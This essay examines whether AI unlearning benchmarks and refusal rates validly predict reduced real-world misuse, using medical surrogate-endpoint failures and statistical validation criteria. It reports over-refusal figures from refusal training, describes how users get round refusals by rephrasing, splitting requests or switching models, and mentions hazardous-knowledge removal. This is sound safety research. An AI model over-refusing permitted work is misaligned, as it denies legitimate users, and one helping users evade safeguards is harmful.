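# Validating unlearning and refusal metrics against real reductions in AI misuse

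## Capability removal, misuse uplift and surrogate endpoints

Capability removal is any change an AI developer makes to stop a model from giving hazardous help, such as working instructions for growing a dangerous virus or breaking into a company's network. The developer can try to erase the hazardous knowledge, or can leave it in the model and withhold it from users. A lower score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) typically counts as successful erasure. Withholding is usually judged by the refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model or its filters decline, with a higher rate counting as success.

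People infer from such numbers that misuse will fall, and published examples are easy to find. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced multiple-choice questions on hazardous science under the subtitle "Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning", although its experiments measured models' answers rather than actual misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards meant to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" of a new family of models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called the next model, GPT-6 Astra, "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" because it responded more safely than its predecessor to challenging requests from real traffic and from testers. These statements may well be true, but each draws a conclusion about the world from a model's behavior under test, and that inference needs its own evidence.

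### Erasing knowledge and withholding it

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it no longer holds, or can no longer use, chosen knowledge. A developer typically gathers a "forget" set of hazardous text and a "retain" set of ordinary text, then trains the model further to lose the knowledge in the first and keep the knowledge in the second. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, circuit breaking. A language model processes text through successive layers, each of which produces a set of numbers called activations. Circuit breaking attaches small components at several layers and trains them to keep the activations for retain text as they were, while turning those for forget text at right angles to their original direction, so that later layers receive scrambled input.

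Lower accuracy on hazardous questions does not establish that a model has lost the underlying knowledge. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) classes a drop in accuracy alone as suppression, and reserves "machine unlearning" for cases where the model matches one retrained without the forget set.

The other way to remove knowledge is to filter it out of the data before training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect terms, which removed 8.42 percent of the main training corpus. A milder version sent some of these documents to a small classifier for a second check. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, with no visible loss in unrelated subjects. They also withstood fine-tuning (further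 training, here by a would-be attacker) on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text related to biological threats. That durability matters most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) ranks strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far.

Withholding changes a model's behaviour. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how a developer trains refusal into an open-weight model. The company first shows a model Reflection's written safety policy and a request, then samples several answers with their reasoning. An automated judge throws out answers that help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Another model rewrites the remaining examples so that their reasoning no longer recites the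 policy, and the model in training learns from them without seeing the policy. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for answering harmless requests, and for declining harmful ones or steering the conversation elsewhere, which Reflection calls pivoting.

The reward has two sides because refusal training tends to make models decline legitimate requests too, which is called over-refusal. Beam's reinforcement learning raised its refusal of harmful requests by 8.3 percent in relative terms and cut its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5 percent. A later stage merged this version with a model trained for coding and reasoning, which undid about half of the gain in refusal and most of the loss in compliance.

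A developer that runs its own model can also put controls around it without changing the model itself. Anthropic's Fable 5 switches to a less capable model after certain biology queries, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut these switches by about 85 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents them as one model in two forms, with additional safeguards on the form for general use. "Safeguard" here means any measure that limits harmful help from a deployed model, including trained refusals, classifiers that screen requests or answers, user monitoring, and account bans.

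A refusal rate depends on the requests tested as much as on the model. Beam refused or pivoted on 88.9 percent of harmful requests in Reflection's own test, averaged over kinds of harm. On the high-risk half of BioTIER, a set of biology prompts from the nonprofit SecureBio, the figure was 64.6 percent.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, which are called the comparator. Suppose 40 out of 100 people manage to fix a dripping tap using a search engine and online videos, and 60 out of another 100 succeed when they also have an AI model. The model's uplift is 20 percentage points. A model can explain plumbing flawlessly and still provide no uplift if its users would have found a video that worked as well.

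Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, carry the idea over to harm: what counts is how much more damage a person could do with the model than conventional tools already allow. They express it as a ratio,

U = (performance with the model) / (performance without it),

which comes to 1.5 for the tap. If nobody succeeds unaided the ratio is infinite, and they treat that as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. The ratio travels well between tasks but hides absolute size. A rise from 1 success in 1,000 attempts to 3 gives the same U as a rise from 20 percent to 60.

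The choice of comparator can determine the measured uplift. If householders already had an older model with which 58 of them could mend the tap, the new one would add 2 points rather than the 20 it seemed to add. Developers of open-weight models rely on this reasoning because similar models are already available and nobody can withdraw them.

### Surrogate and true endpoints

In medicine, an endpoint is an outcome that a clinical trial measures. The true endpoint is the outcome that matters, and a surrogate endpoint is a substitute that investigators can observe sooner or more cheaply. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* describes a surrogate as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient "feels, functions, or survives", and adds that it does not measure the benefit itself but should predict it.

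Blood pressure is the standard example of a surrogate endpoint. Patients feel no better and can do no more right after it is lowered, as Ellenberg (1993) points out in *Surrogate endpoints*. Doctors lower it to prevent strokes and heart attacks, and regulators accept it in place of those outcomes because the evidence is extensive and of several kinds. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, list long-running studies in which people with high blood pressure had more vascular disease. They also list randomised trials in which drugs that lowered blood pressure reduced strokes by about as much as the long-running studies would have predicted. A trial report reproduced as a model in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* cites a pooled analysis of 123 drug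 trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure were associated with larger reductions in stroke.

Drug developers use surrogate endpoints because strokes take years to accumulate and because some outcome trials would be unethical. The practice is routine, and the FDA approved 45 percent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 based on a surrogate. But surrogates can be badly misleading. In the CAST trial, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats raised the death rate. Even a validated surrogate can mislead in a new setting, according to the FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*, usually because a treatment has other effects that the surrogate does not capture.

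In these terms a safeguard is the treatment, and a benchmark score or refusal rate is the surrogate. The true endpoint is what people who intend harm manage to do.

### From a benchmark score to real misuse

Two intermediate steps connect the benchmark score that a developer publishes with real misuse, the outcome that the public cares about: what a person with the model can do on paper or on a computer, and what that person can do in a laboratory. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing tests in much the same way, into tests of knowledge, applied capability, refusal and real-world uplift. Refusal falls slightly outside this sequence. It determines whether a model reveals its knowledge, and refusal tests measure only the model's reply.

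Work on the middle links is recent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices' performance on paper, using biology questions and, for those who could program, coding tasks. The Active Site trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested performance in the laboratory, following 153 novices through eight weeks of bench work.

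Beam shows that measures at different points along the chain can give very different results for the same model. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens it scored 61 percent, the highest of 13 open-weight models and about twice the reference score for human experts. Reflection then gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, ten of them with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. An expert graded the plans, and the study involved no laboratory work. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user with 56 points accounted for about 85 percent of that group's total.

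Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial was too small to support that conclusion. One non-zero score among ten people is compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The trial also had no group working from the internet alone, so it could compare the two models with each other but could not measure what either adds to a search engine. It does show that a model can give expert-level answers while most novices fail to turn them into a plan, at least in five hours.

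The last link is seldom observed. Catastrophic misuse is too rare to reveal much about whether a safeguard works. For a kind of attack that happens once in ten years on average, the probability of five years without one is about 61 percent if a safeguard does nothing and 78 percent if it halves the rate, so such a period would hardly distinguish the two cases. People who plan attacks also hide what they are doing, and testers withhold some details themselves. Reflection's graders, for example, left several key steps out of their marking scheme so that it could not serve as a guide. Researchers cannot ethically give a model to people who intend harm and wait to see what they do with it, so they use safer tasks in place of the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues concede that success at such proxy tasks does not always predict success at the real tasks.

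So some substitute measure is unavoidable, but medicine can check its surrogates against the outcomes that matter. A trial of a blood-pressure drug can count strokes if it follows enough patients for long enough, and that count tests whether blood pressure is a good surrogate. A trial of a safeguard can only measure results in the laboratory, which are closer to real misuse than unlearning or refusal scores are, but are still surrogates.

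### Hazard tests and removal metrics

A hazard test is meant to tell dangerous models from harmless ones. To validate it, researchers would score many models, have people work with each, and check that people accomplish more with the high scorers. Developers often use the same score as a removal metric. They alter one model, see its score fall, and conclude that it has become less dangerous. To validate that conclusion, researchers would need to compare what people accomplish with the original and altered versions of that model.

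A hazard test's success with unaltered models does not carry over to models trained to score lower on it, because an unaltered model's score is correlated with its other abilities. Unaltered models that do well on virology questions generally also know more science, reason better and cope better with confused users. Any of these abilities may be what helps a novice, and training that lowers the score does not necessarily change them.

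Breast-cancer patients whose tumours disappear completely under drug treatment before surgery live longer than those whose tumours do not. Yet *Timing and extent of response in colorectal cancer* cites a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which the treatments' effect on complete disappearance accounted for only 9 percent of their effect on long-term outlook. Disappearance helps predict which patients will do well, but it is much less useful for choosing between drugs. A trial report in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes a similar gap. The investigators write that very high levels of parathyroid hormone go with higher rates of death and fracture, but that no published data document a clear clinical benefit from lowering the hormone by the 30 percent their trial aimed for. They were using the hormone as a removal metric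 when the evidence supported it only as a hazard test.

An AI safeguard's score can improve in several ways without any reduction in the danger of misuse. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found that some methods left models with almost equally low scores but very different amounts of knowledge that an attacker could recover. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did poorly from memory but well when given the relevant passage, which is how a person with a search engine would use them. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably add that someone who can find the passage may not need the model. Refusal metrics can miss harmful information that still gets through. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, notes that a label such as "warned" or "redacted" does not show what information remains in the delivered answer, and declines to infer any reduction in biological risk from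 refusal results.

Even a safeguard that works as well as its score suggests can fail to reduce misuse if users switch to other models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusal rates for the same dangerous requests ranged from under 10 percent to almost 100 percent across 52 models. SecureBio puts the best open-weight models only about four months behind the closed ones in capability, and argues that strong refusals in a closed model offer little practical security while capable, permissive alternatives are free to download.

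This distinction matters for a shortcut that Vaccaro and colleagues propose. They suggest fitting a regression that predicts uplift from public benchmark scores and saving trials with people for spot checks, because such trials are slow. This could work well for a new version of an ordinary model. But a regression fitted to ordinary models would predict a large fall in uplift for a model that has just undergone unlearning, because low scores and low uplift went together in the models used to fit it. Only a trial with the altered model could show whether uplift had actually fallen.

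## How surrogate endpoints have failed and succeeded in medicine

In the 1980s, cardiologists had a good hazard test for heart attack survivors: ventricular arrhythmia, in which the lower chambers of the heart beat out of turn. Patients who had it were almost four times as likely to die of heart complications. It seemed natural to use the same measurement as a removal metric, on the assumption that suppressing the extra beats would reduce deaths.

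### The CAST trial

Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats well. The FDA approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias before anyone had tested whether they prevented deaths. According to Fleming and DeMets's *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), more than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States.

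The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing the assumption at 27 centres in June 1987. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's public record, describes how investigators first gave candidates the drugs openly to see who responded. They then randomly assigned the responders to a drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. The drugs had therefore already worked on the surrogate in everyone who entered the comparison.

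In April 1989 CAST's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped both drugs. In the final count, after ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 percent) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators later found that moricizine also raised the risk of death.

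The investigators could not explain the deaths. Fainting, new heart attacks and other non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups, so watching for side effects would have given little warning. A doctor in ordinary practice would also have had little reason to suspect the drugs, since some of these patients would have died anyway. The investigators could detect the harm only because they had a placebo group for comparison.

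### The ILLUMINATE trial

High-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol looked like a promising target because people with more of it have less heart disease. Researchers had also found people in Japan with extremely high HDL, caused by an inherited lack of a protein called CETP, so Pfizer developed torcetrapib, a drug that blocks CETP.

ILLUMINATE enrolled 15,067 people with cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. All of them took atorvastatin, which lowers low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries. Investigators randomly assigned 7,533 of them to add torcetrapib and 7,534 to add a placebo, and planned to follow them for four and a half years. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports that after one year HDL had risen by 72.1 percent in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 24.9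 percent, both of which were changes doctors wanted.

On December 1, 2006, the safety board counted 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the comparison group, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006). Pfizer announced the next day that it was ending the drug's development. In the final analysis, 1.2 percent of patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 0.8 percent of the comparison group, a 58 percent higher hazard of death (95 percent confidence interval 14 to 119 percent). American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports 49 deaths from cardiovascular causes with torcetrapib and 35 without it, and 40 and 20 deaths from other causes. Heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events were also more common with torcetrapib, at 6.2 percent compared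 with 5.0 percent.

Part of the explanation is that torcetrapib did more than block CETP. It also raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone, which can damage blood vessels. In *Illuminating HDL*, Rader (2007) judged that these effects probably contributed to the cardiovascular deaths, but found the extra deaths from cancer (24 with the drug against 14 without it) and infection (9 against 0) much harder to explain. Eighteen years later, Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025) were still looking for explanations in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*. They used blood samples in which 200 of 1,129 measured proteins had changed after three months on the drug. Genetic evidence suggested that the changes in four of these proteins would raise blood pressure.

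Later drugs of the same class suggested that HDL was also a poor surrogate endpoint. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about 30 percent, barely changed LDL or blood pressure, and made no difference to cardiovascular events among 15,871 patients. Anacetrapib, which also lowered LDL, reduced major coronary events from 11.8 to 10.8 percent among 30,449 patients. Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, argue that the fall in LDL explains this benefit and the rise in HDL does not. Their team includes staff of a company developing another such drug, but the dalcetrapib result supports their argument, as does the finding that gene variants that raise HDL alone show no association with heart disease. Torcetrapib probably had toxic effects of its own, and its most impressive result was a rise in HDL, which did not matter much for heart disease.

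### HIV viral load

Early trials of HIV drugs relied on CD4 cell counts, a surrogate that predicted patients' outcomes poorly. HIV destroys these immune cells, so doctors expected a treatment that preserved them to delay AIDS. Fleming and DeMets found that CD4 counts improved significantly in seven of the eight trials they reviewed where treatment delayed AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where it did not. The Concorde trial compared immediate with delayed zidovudine in 1,749 infected people without symptoms. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts higher, yet 95 people in that group died, compared with 76 in the delayed group.

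Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, was a much more successful surrogate endpoint. Fleming and DeMets had doubts about it too in 1996, because the large reductions recorded by then had been short-lived. But in July 1997 an FDA advisory committee agreed that it could stand in for illness and death in drug trials.

FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002) describes the evidence for viral load as a surrogate endpoint. Scientists from government, universities and drug companies pooled data on more than 5,000 patients from multiple trials and compared changes in viral load during treatment with patients' later outcomes. Larger early falls were associated with less disease progression and fewer deaths, regardless of starting CD4 count, previous use of HIV drugs or treatment regimen. In 16 randomised trials of an older class of HIV drug, each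 tenfold fall in viral load by week 24 was associated with a 51 percent lower hazard of AIDS or death. Doctors also saw HIV-related illness decline as combination therapy spread.

Even then, the committee attached conditions. It agreed that a fall in viral load lasting about 24 weeks could support provisional approval, but full approval would require suppression for at least 48 weeks, and it wanted changes in CD4 counts to be consistent with the fall. Seachrist, reporting on the meeting for BioWorld, quotes the panel's chair calling the data "extraordinarily strong" and insisting on further studies after approval. That caution was reasonable because, in the 16 older trials, two treatment comparisons could show similar differences in viral load but different effects on AIDS and death. Gilbert, DeGruttola and colleagues (2001) add in *Virologic and regimen termination surrogate end points in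 AIDS clinical trials* that viral load does not always reflect a drug's toxicity or the resistance it can cause to future treatments.

### Four ways a surrogate fails, and their AI counterparts

Fleming and DeMets sort surrogate failures into four patterns, based on how the surrogate relates to the causes of the outcome. They acknowledge that assigning a real failure to one of these patterns involves speculation, even in hindsight. The AI counterparts of these patterns are more speculative, and are best read as possibilities that a validation study would have to rule out.

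**The surrogate is not on the path to the outcome.** Fleming and DeMets worried about this in a trial that tested whether finasteride prevents prostate cancer by counting cancers found by biopsy. About 30 percent of men over 50 have a small prostate cancer, but fewer than 3 percent develop a fatal one, so the drug could prevent many cancers that would never have harmed anyone. A language model benchmark has the same problem when lack of the tested facts is not what stops people from misusing the model. Beam, for example, gave expert-level answers that most novices could not turn into a plan. If novices fail because they cannot organise a project or keep cells alive, then erasing facts they were unable to use will lower a benchmark score without changing their success rate.

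**The intervention blocks only one of several paths.** The surrogate measures a real cause of the disease, but the disease has other causes that the drug doesn't affect. Unlearning has this weakness when an attacker needs the erased knowledge and the model has really lost it, but the attacker can find it in a published paper or another model. The protection then depends on how much time and skill getting it from there takes. Erasing a fact that appears in the first search result offers almost no protection, while erasing one scattered across forty specialist papers may offer a good deal.

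**A treatment can work in a way the surrogate doesn't measure**, which makes a good treatment look useless. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have immune cells that swallow bacteria but cannot kill them. Researchers expected the drug interferon-gamma to restore this ability, and first planned a trial that would measure only that. They then redesigned the trial to count serious infections as well. The drug reduced those infections by 70 percent without detectably changing the cells' ability to kill bacteria. Account bans could work similarly. A developer that spots someone planning an attack and closes the account may prevent harm, while the model still refuses the same share of test requests. Anyone who judged safeguards by the refusal rate alone would conclude that the bans did nothing.

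**The intervention has other effects.** Fleming and DeMets think this is usually the most plausible explanation when a surrogate fails. In a four-year trial with 202 participants, sodium fluoride increased women's spinal bone density by 35 percent, but the new bone was brittle. Women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among women on placebo. Removing a model's capabilities can also do harm by hampering defenders, because someone patching a software flaw or developing a vaccine asks many of the same questions as an attacker. It can also send users to unguarded models, where they may get more help and the first developer can no longer see what they are doing.

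These side effects may grow as a safeguard becomes stricter. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a cancer treatment whose lethal toxicity rises in proportion to its benefit through the surrogate, so better surrogate results may not improve survival. Stricter refusals could likewise bring no net benefit if each additional block hinders defenders as much as attackers.

### The surrogate paradox

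A treatment can make outcomes worse even when it improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes. In *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) call this the surrogate paradox and give the arrhythmia drugs as their example.

Suppose 1,000 people want a model's help with the same harmful project. Half of them ask clumsily and the model refuses, but 2 percent of them succeed anyway. The other half are more determined and get answers, and 10 percent of them succeed. The developer then tightens the safeguard, and the model also refuses 400 of the determined people. Those 400 switch to an unguarded model that is better at the task, and 15 percent of them succeed.

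| | Refused | Successes among refused | Answered | Successes among answered | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 10 (2%) | 500 | 50 (10%) | 60 |
| After | 900 | 70 (7.8%) | 100 | 10 (10%) | 80 |

The refusal rate has risen from 50 to 90 percent. Refusal looks protective, because people whom the model refused did worse than people whom it answered, both before and after the change. Yet successes have risen by a third. The example assumes that the 400 had stayed with the first model out of habit when a more useful one was available. If only 5 percent of them succeeded with the unguarded model, total successes would fall to 40 and the safeguard would have reduced misuse, but the refusal rate would still be 90 percent.

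Similarly, torcetrapib increased major cardiovascular events overall in the ILLUMINATE trial, but Rader points out that among patients taking the drug, those whose HDL rose more had fewer such events. An analyst who looked only at the treated patients might have recommended a higher dose.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways the paradox can arise. First, the treatment may have a direct effect that works against its benefit through the surrogate, as the move to a better model does in the example. Second, another factor may make the surrogate and the outcome correlate without either causing the other. For example, clumsy requests are easier to refuse, and clumsy people tend to fail anyway. Third, the treatment may improve the surrogate in one group while the outcome depends on another, as when a model refuses more requests from curious students but no more from skilled attackers.

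The statistician VanderWeele turned these into three questions to ask about any proposed surrogate, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out. If the answer to all three is "probably not", we can be more confident in the surrogate, although this remains a matter of judgement. For refusal rates, it is currently hard to answer "probably not" to even one of them.

### Where the medical analogy is weak

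If researchers establish a relationship in one decade, such as that between blood pressure and stroke, it has a fair chance of holding in the next because patients do not adapt to defeat a drug. But someone who wants to misuse a model can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, splitting it into innocent-looking parts or trying another model, and can tell others what worked. A link between refusals and misuse could therefore exist when researchers measure it but disappear within a year.

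HIV is a partial exception because the virus evolves resistance to drugs, although it does not plan. When it becomes resistant, it multiplies again, and the rising viral load shows doctors that treatment is failing. By contrast, a model's refusal rate on a fixed set of requests stays the same when attackers find a phrasing that the test set lacks or switch to another model.

A safeguard can also prevent more misuse than a test of the model's replies would show. Some people may give up after one refusal, or never try because they expect someone to report them.

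The analogy may also exaggerate the risk that a safeguard does harm. A drug can disturb hundreds of processes in the body, while erasing virology from a model does not directly help anyone grow a virus. A safeguard could increase misuse if people responded in particular ways, such as by switching to something more dangerous, or if a developer released a more capable model because of a good score, much as doctors gave arrhythmia drugs to hundreds of thousands of people based on heart tracings. A safeguard seems more likely to achieve less than its score implies than to increase misuse, so the death counts in CAST are a poor guide to how often safeguards do harm.

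### What this adds to the burden of proof

*The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) quotes an international guideline on trial statistics that lists three kinds of evidence for a surrogate: a biologically plausible link to the outcome, studies of patients in which the surrogate predicts the outcome, and trials showing that treatment effects on the surrogate correspond to effects on the outcome. Viral load had all three, whereas arrhythmia suppression and HDL had only the first two when their trials began.

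The argument that a model which knows less, or refuses more, must be less useful to an attacker is evidence of the first kind. Showing that people accomplish more with high-scoring models would add the second. Those two kinds were not enough to protect the patients in CAST, so a developer who claims that a safeguard has reduced misuse also needs the third kind, which compares what people achieve with and without the safeguard. Because attackers adapt, participants must be free to rephrase their requests and use other tools, and someone has to repeat the comparison as the alternatives improve. The formal criteria for a surrogate make the third kind of evidence more exact but cannot replace it.

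Evidence about one intervention may not apply to another. In 50 trials of various cholesterol-lowering treatments, deaths from heart disease fell by 9 percent but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, leaving total deaths about 1 percent higher. In a later trial, total deaths were 30 percent lower with simvastatin, which also lowers cholesterol. By the same reasoning, a study showing that refusal training reduces what novices can do would provide little evidence about unlearning, even if both changed scores on the same benchmark.

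A surrogate needs less validation when a developer is only using it to decide what to work on next. Fleming and DeMets recommend surrogates for early trials, which test whether a drug is active enough to deserve a large study. Refusal rates can guide refusal training in the same way, since a model that still answers most harmful requests needs more training. But an unchanged refusal rate is a poor reason to abandon monitoring or account bans, which may reduce misuse without affecting that rate, just as interferon-gamma worked without changing its surrogate.

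## The statistical tests of a surrogate endpoint

Statisticians write Z for the intervention, S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint. In the CAST trial, Z was the drug or placebo a patient took, S was the number of extra heartbeats and T was death.

### Prentice's definition and criteria

In the 1980s, medical researchers used the word "surrogate" for almost any endpoint that they measured in place of another. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed something stricter. S is a surrogate for T only if a test of whether Z affects S is also a valid test of whether Z affects T. In symbols,

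f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T).

Here f(S) is the distribution of S among all participants, and f(S | Z) is its distribution within each treatment group. The treatment must leave the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the true endpoint unchanged. The definition does not require the sizes of the two effects to match.

Because Z appears in the definition, a measure can be a surrogate for one kind of treatment and not for another. Prentice gives the example of smoking histories, which might stand in for lung cancer in a comparison of anti-smoking courses but would be useless in a comparison of pills meant to prevent lung cancer.

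Checking the definition directly would take a large number of trials, so statisticians usually check four criteria instead:

- Z affects S.
- Z affects T.
- S is associated with T.
- Among people with the same S, T does not depend on Z: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The last criterion is by far the most demanding. It is often called full capture because S must capture the treatment's entire effect on T. If it holds, people with the same value of S do equally well in both groups, and the treatment can change T only by changing how many people have each value. A treatment that doesn't change S therefore can't change T.

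The reverse does not follow. As *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* points out, full capture does not guarantee that a treatment which changes S also changes T. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, made up a set of data in which it doesn't:

| Value of S | People who have the outcome T | Control group | Treated group |
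|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50 | 150 |
| Middle | 50% | 300 | 100 |
| High | 80% | 150 | 250 |
| Total with the outcome | | 280 of 500 | 280 of 500 |

The treatment moves 200 people out of the middle row, 100 up and 100 down, and these movements cancel out. An AI safeguard could do the same if it turned some partial answers into refusals and others into complete answers.

Full capture is hard to achieve even when the surrogate is a simple yes or no. Prentice considers whether a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer could stand in for death in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women outside it had almost no risk of dying, but narrow enough that women inside it had the same risk whether or not they had been offered screening. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

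Refusals must meet two similar requirements. People the model refuses must succeed equally often with the original and modified versions, and so must people it answers. The invented example of the surrogate paradox fails the first requirement, because success among refused people rose from 2 to 7.8 percent when the developer tightened the safeguard.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met his standard. He cited a large heart trial that reduced blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues (2004), in *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm*, quote a later comment in which Prentice says he had wanted to show that an early surrogate is directly informative "only in very special circumstances", not to encourage people to adopt the criteria.

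### Why a non-significant result does not prove full capture

Full capture requires that the treatment has no effect on T after adjustment for S. A significance test can provide evidence that such an effect exists, but a nonsignificant result may mean either that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect it.

*Statistical validation of intermediate endpoints for chronic diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) illustrates this with a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The trial followed 3,806 men with high cholesterol for an average of 7.4 years. S was a man's cholesterol after one year, and T was a heart attack or death from coronary heart disease. T occurred in 8.8 percent of men on placebo and 6.9 percent of men on the drug.

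The drug's effect was −0.261 on the log-odds scale, where zero means no effect, with a standard error of 0.122. (The standard error indicates how far chance is likely to have moved an estimate.) After adjustment for cholesterol, the effect was −0.131, with a standard error of 0.134. That is not significantly different from zero, so cholesterol passes the test. But the remaining effect is half the original, and its 95 percent confidence interval, from about −0.39 to 0.13, includes both zero and the original effect. Freedman and colleagues conclude only that the data are "not inconsistent" with full capture, which they call a rather weak form of validation.

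A smaller trial would have had a wider interval and so passed more easily. With ten people in each group, as in Reflection AI's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3, the test would rarely reject full capture, no matter how poor the surrogate was.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggested estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for:

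proportion explained = 1 − (effect of Z on T, adjusted for S) / (unadjusted effect of Z on T).

A value of 0 means that the surrogate explains none of the treatment's effect, and 1 means that it explains all of it. For cholestyramine the value is 1 − (0.131 / 0.261), or 0.50. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 5.91, which is consistent with cholesterol explaining as little as 7 percent of the drug's benefit or all of it.

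The interval is very wide because the formula divides by the unadjusted effect, which is often small and uncertain. Suppose a safeguard really cuts people's success rate by 10 percentage points, and by 2 points after adjustment for the surrogate. The true proportion explained is then 0.8. If a trial happens to recruit people who make the safeguard look 6 points less effective, both before and after adjustment, the two estimates are 4 and −4, and the proportion explained is 2.0. If the people recruited make it look 6 points more effective instead, the estimates are 16 and 8, and the proportion explained is 0.5.

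*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) examined two large ovarian cancer trials, with time until the cancer progressed as S and survival time as T. The treatment's effect on survival was 0.149 before adjusting for S and −0.051 after, so the proportion explained was 1.34. The paper also examined a trial for an eye disease that gradually destroys vision, where the proportion was 0.61, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 1.41.

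Larger trials help, but they have to be much larger. Freedman and colleagues calculated the chance of showing that a surrogate explains at least half of a treatment's effect when it really explains all of it. In the most favourable case they considered, the chance was 39 percent if the effect was twice its standard error, which most trials have trouble reaching, and 92 percent if it was four times. Halving the standard error to get from two to four takes about four times as many people.

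The proportion explained also depends on how the analyst measures the effect. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, switching from log odds to excess odds raises it from 0.5 to 0.73. There is often no strong reason to prefer either measure.

### Comparing effects across trials

A more basic problem is that one trial provides only one effect on S and one effect on T. In the ovarian cancer trials, the effect on time to progression was 0.228 and the effect on survival was 0.149, a ratio of 0.65. Using this ratio to predict the next treatment's effect on survival from its effect on progression assumes that the ratio is the same for both treatments, and a single pair of effects can't show whether it is.

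Buyse and colleagues use many trials and treat each one as a point, in two stages. The first stage estimates both effects within each trial. For trial number i,

S = μSi + αi Z + error,

T = μTi + βi Z + error.

The two μ terms are the average values of S and T in the control group, αi is the treatment's effect on S, and βi is its effect on T. The errors are the differences between people that the treatment doesn't account for. The squared correlation between the two errors is the individual-level R-squared, which measures how well S predicts T among people in the same treatment group.

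The second stage plots βi against αi, with one point per trial, and fits a line. (A fuller version also uses the control group's average S.) The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in the effects on T that the line accounts for. If it is 1, a treatment's effect on S predicts its effect on T exactly.

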